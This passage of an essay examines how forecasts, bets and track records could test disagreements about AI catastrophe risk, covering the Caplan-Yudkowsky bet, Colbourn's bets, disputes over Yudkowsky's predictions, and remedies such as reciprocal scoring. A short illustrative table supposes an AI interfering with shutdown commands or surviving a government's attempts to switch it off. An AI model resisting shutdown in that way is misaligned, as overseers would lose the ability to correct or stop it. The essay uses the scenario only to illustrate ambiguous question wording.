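| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these figures, the camps would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn made up the figures to show what is possible, and thinks the camps' actual arguments suggest their beliefs differed too.

With this method, experts would still be trying to quantify something nobody can measure, and they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. Their answers can also be combined in several ways. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined belief is 32% if they treat the remainder as ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if they treat it as evidence against catastrophe.

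A wide range between belief and plausibility commits a person to very little, which is the bigger drawback for testing the camps. Someone who gives an event a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% can claim that the forecast fits whether or not the event happens. Lohn recommends asking for these figures in addition to the probability, so a registered forecast could include all three.

### Betting on the end of the world

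In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event, so a pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. As Caplan (2017) reported, he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI had ended the world by 1 January 2030. If any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then, Caplan wins.

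The terms may be weaker evidence than they seem that Yudkowsky thought doom quite likely. If he valued money in 2017 and 2030 equally and had no other way to get the $100 early, he would expect to gain only if he put the chance of doom above 50%. But he could presumably have borrowed the money elsewhere, and Caplan could have invested his. The table compares the bet with both alternatives, at an interest rate of 2% above inflation.

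| | World survives to 2030 | AI ends it first |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan bets $100 | Gets $200 | Gets nothing |
| Caplan invests $100 | Gets $129 | Gets nothing |
| Yudkowsky bets | Repays $200 | Repays nothing |
| Yudkowsky borrows $100 | Repays $129 | Repays nothing |

The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky doesn't reveal how likely either man thinks doom is. Whatever probabilities they hold, Caplan does better by betting if he would otherwise have saved the money until 2030, and Yudkowsky would do better with an ordinary loan at 2%. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan himself called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends.

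Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of his views. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly arranged for Caplan to bet on humanity's survival. But he added that when he imagined using Caplan's luck this way, survival to 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

Other commenters objected that the sum was trivial and that Caplan was relying on Yudkowsky to pay. A larger bet would fix the first problem but make the second worse, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030.

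Greg Colbourn, who has put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrives, later accepted a similar bet, which Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes as the first since Yudkowsky's. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet with another skeptic that runs to the end of 2027. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that he wanted to show how serious he was, that a smaller amount wouldn't have had the same impact, and that he had offered to go up to $250,000. His bets are better evidence of sincerity than Yudkowsky's bet, but a bet made partly for publicity doesn't give a precise probability either.

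### What people risk by being specific

Reputation may matter more than money. Karger and colleagues suspected that fear of embarrassment explained why the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, but a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late would explain this equally well. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people in advance when they expect the first clear signs of danger. Someone who gives unremarkable forecasts for 2028 is being inconsistent if they expect signs by then, but not if they expect none before 2040.

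Fear of embarrassment could affect skeptics too. A very low forecast for 2100 is equally safe for their reputations, because few of them will be alive to see the result, and an earlier catastrophe might leave no one to point out the error.

Short-range records can also mislead people about who understands long-range risks. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that forecasters may learn from short questions that things change slowly, then wrongly apply that lesson to long ones. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a major catastrophe each year. One would come about every 50 years, and until then forecasters who said 2% would have a worse record than those who said less. After 20 quiet years, the likelihood ratio would favor someone who said 0.1% every year over someone who said 2% by about 1.5 to 1. If the catastrophe came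 the next year, that year alone would favor the person who said 2% by 20 to 1, but nobody would be left to correct the record if the catastrophe were extinction.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022, Metaculus users moved their forecast for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for reacting to news that hadn't changed his own view, and asked what their forecast would look like three years later. When they moved it by a similar amount in May, he mocked them again.

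In reply, the LessWrong essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. It argues that to earn credit, forecasters must pre-register clear predictions with probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said that he avoided giving probabilities for AGI dates because he feared they would be "stupider than my intuitions", and because the subject was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that people get better at giving probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky was already telling people they were doomed.

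Kokotajlo thought the essay was unfair because Yudkowsky hadn't literally claimed to have a great forecasting record. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied". But Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself. Another reader, adamShimi, defended Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, arguing that there was too little information for a precise forecast. Jotto999 replied that someone who is very uncertain can give a very wide range.

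Yudkowsky argued that by asking his question in April he had implicitly predicted another shift in the forecast within three years, and that the shift had come within a month. Tyre pointed out that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another reader thought most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year shift within three years. The median kept moving in both directions, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later back to 2038.

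A month after the essay, Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's older predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and judged them unfavorably. Garfinkel later acknowledged that the post should have explained how he chose the examples. One of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that Jotto999 had shared the post approvingly even though it relied on equally informal evidence. Jotto999 agreed that it wasn't a proper forecasting record either. Without recorded forecasts to count, Yudkowsky's critics and supporters could choose which predictions to remember.

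### When two people answer different questions

Even people willing to commit to numbers may have different events in mind. Under the same essay, Christiano argued that one of Yudkowsky's claims from the 2008 debate with Hanson had aged badly. Yudkowsky had thought a small group might build an AI that quickly took over the world, but by 2022 the leading projects cost billions. The LessWrong user habryka replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, so small teams were still doing leading work. Christiano answered that even fewer people had made GPT-2, but it was nowhere near taking over the world. Christiano was asking who could take over, while habryka was asking who could do the best research. When OpenAI later credited nearly 300 people for GPT-4, habryka accepted this as evidence against his version of the claim.

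"AI resists shutdown by 2030" could cause the same confusion. Here are three possible meanings, with invented forecasts:

| Meaning | Pessimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| A model interferes with a shutdown command in a laboratory test | 98% | 90% |
| A company fails for a day to switch off a system it is using | 40% | 5% |
| A system survives a government's attempts to switch it off for a month | 15% | 0.5% |

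If nobody specifies the meaning, the pessimist may think of the government and say 15%, while the skeptic thinks of the laboratory and says 90%. A judge might rule after a laboratory test that the event had happened, and the result would appear to favor the skeptic by 6 to 1, even though the pessimist gave the higher probability for every meaning. The two would also have promised to change their minds in response to different events. Participants in the 2023 study probably interpreted the METR question differently too.

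Precise wording can also make a prediction less relevant to the dispute over risk. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An outsider can judge an exam result, but many skeptics would see no reason to worry about it.

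### Remedies and what they fix

Asking about each meaning separately, as in the table, stops people from answering different questions. It also shows where their forecasts diverge. In that example, the pair nearly agree about the laboratory but disagree by a factor of 30 about the government.

If two people bet on economic change instead of extinction, the winner can collect. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of such a bet. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several extreme changes, such as an enormous rise in world output, plausibly happens in any year before the end of 2044. Caplan decides what is plausible, so Karnofsky has to trust him to be fair, though "plausibly" is a generous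 standard. The bet tests whether AI transforms the economy, but not whether it brings abundance or disaster, since Karnofsky could win either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these happen often enough to show who predicts them well. They consider exam questions a weak measure, so they suggest measuring how AI changes people's work, or forecasting its effect on jobs and military spending. Such forecasts would suit skeptics who refuse to estimate extinction risk, although a good record on them wouldn't show who is right about that risk.

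Jotto999 wanted Yudkowsky to open a public Metaculus profile and let the site score his forecasts. This would prevent him and his critics from choosing examples afterwards. One reader objected that forecasting there takes a lot of time for no reward, and that Metaculus at least used to penalize people who didn't keep updating their forecasts. A short list of forecasts with fixed dates would take less work, but the results would depend more on luck.

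For questions that nobody can settle in time, researchers can pay people for predicting one another's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It gives people a reason to make an effort without having to wait until 2100 to be paid. But once a tournament has published its medians, participants in the next one can earn money by staying close to them, and their agreement would then not be evidence that they were right.

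The conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues developed address the pessimists' complaint about intermediate predictions, because a pessimist with no prediction for 2030 can name an event for 2050. The method can't help someone who expects no visible sign before the catastrophe. That person could still register a prediction that AI will look safe until the end, but it wouldn't distinguish them from optimists, who also expect AI to look safe.
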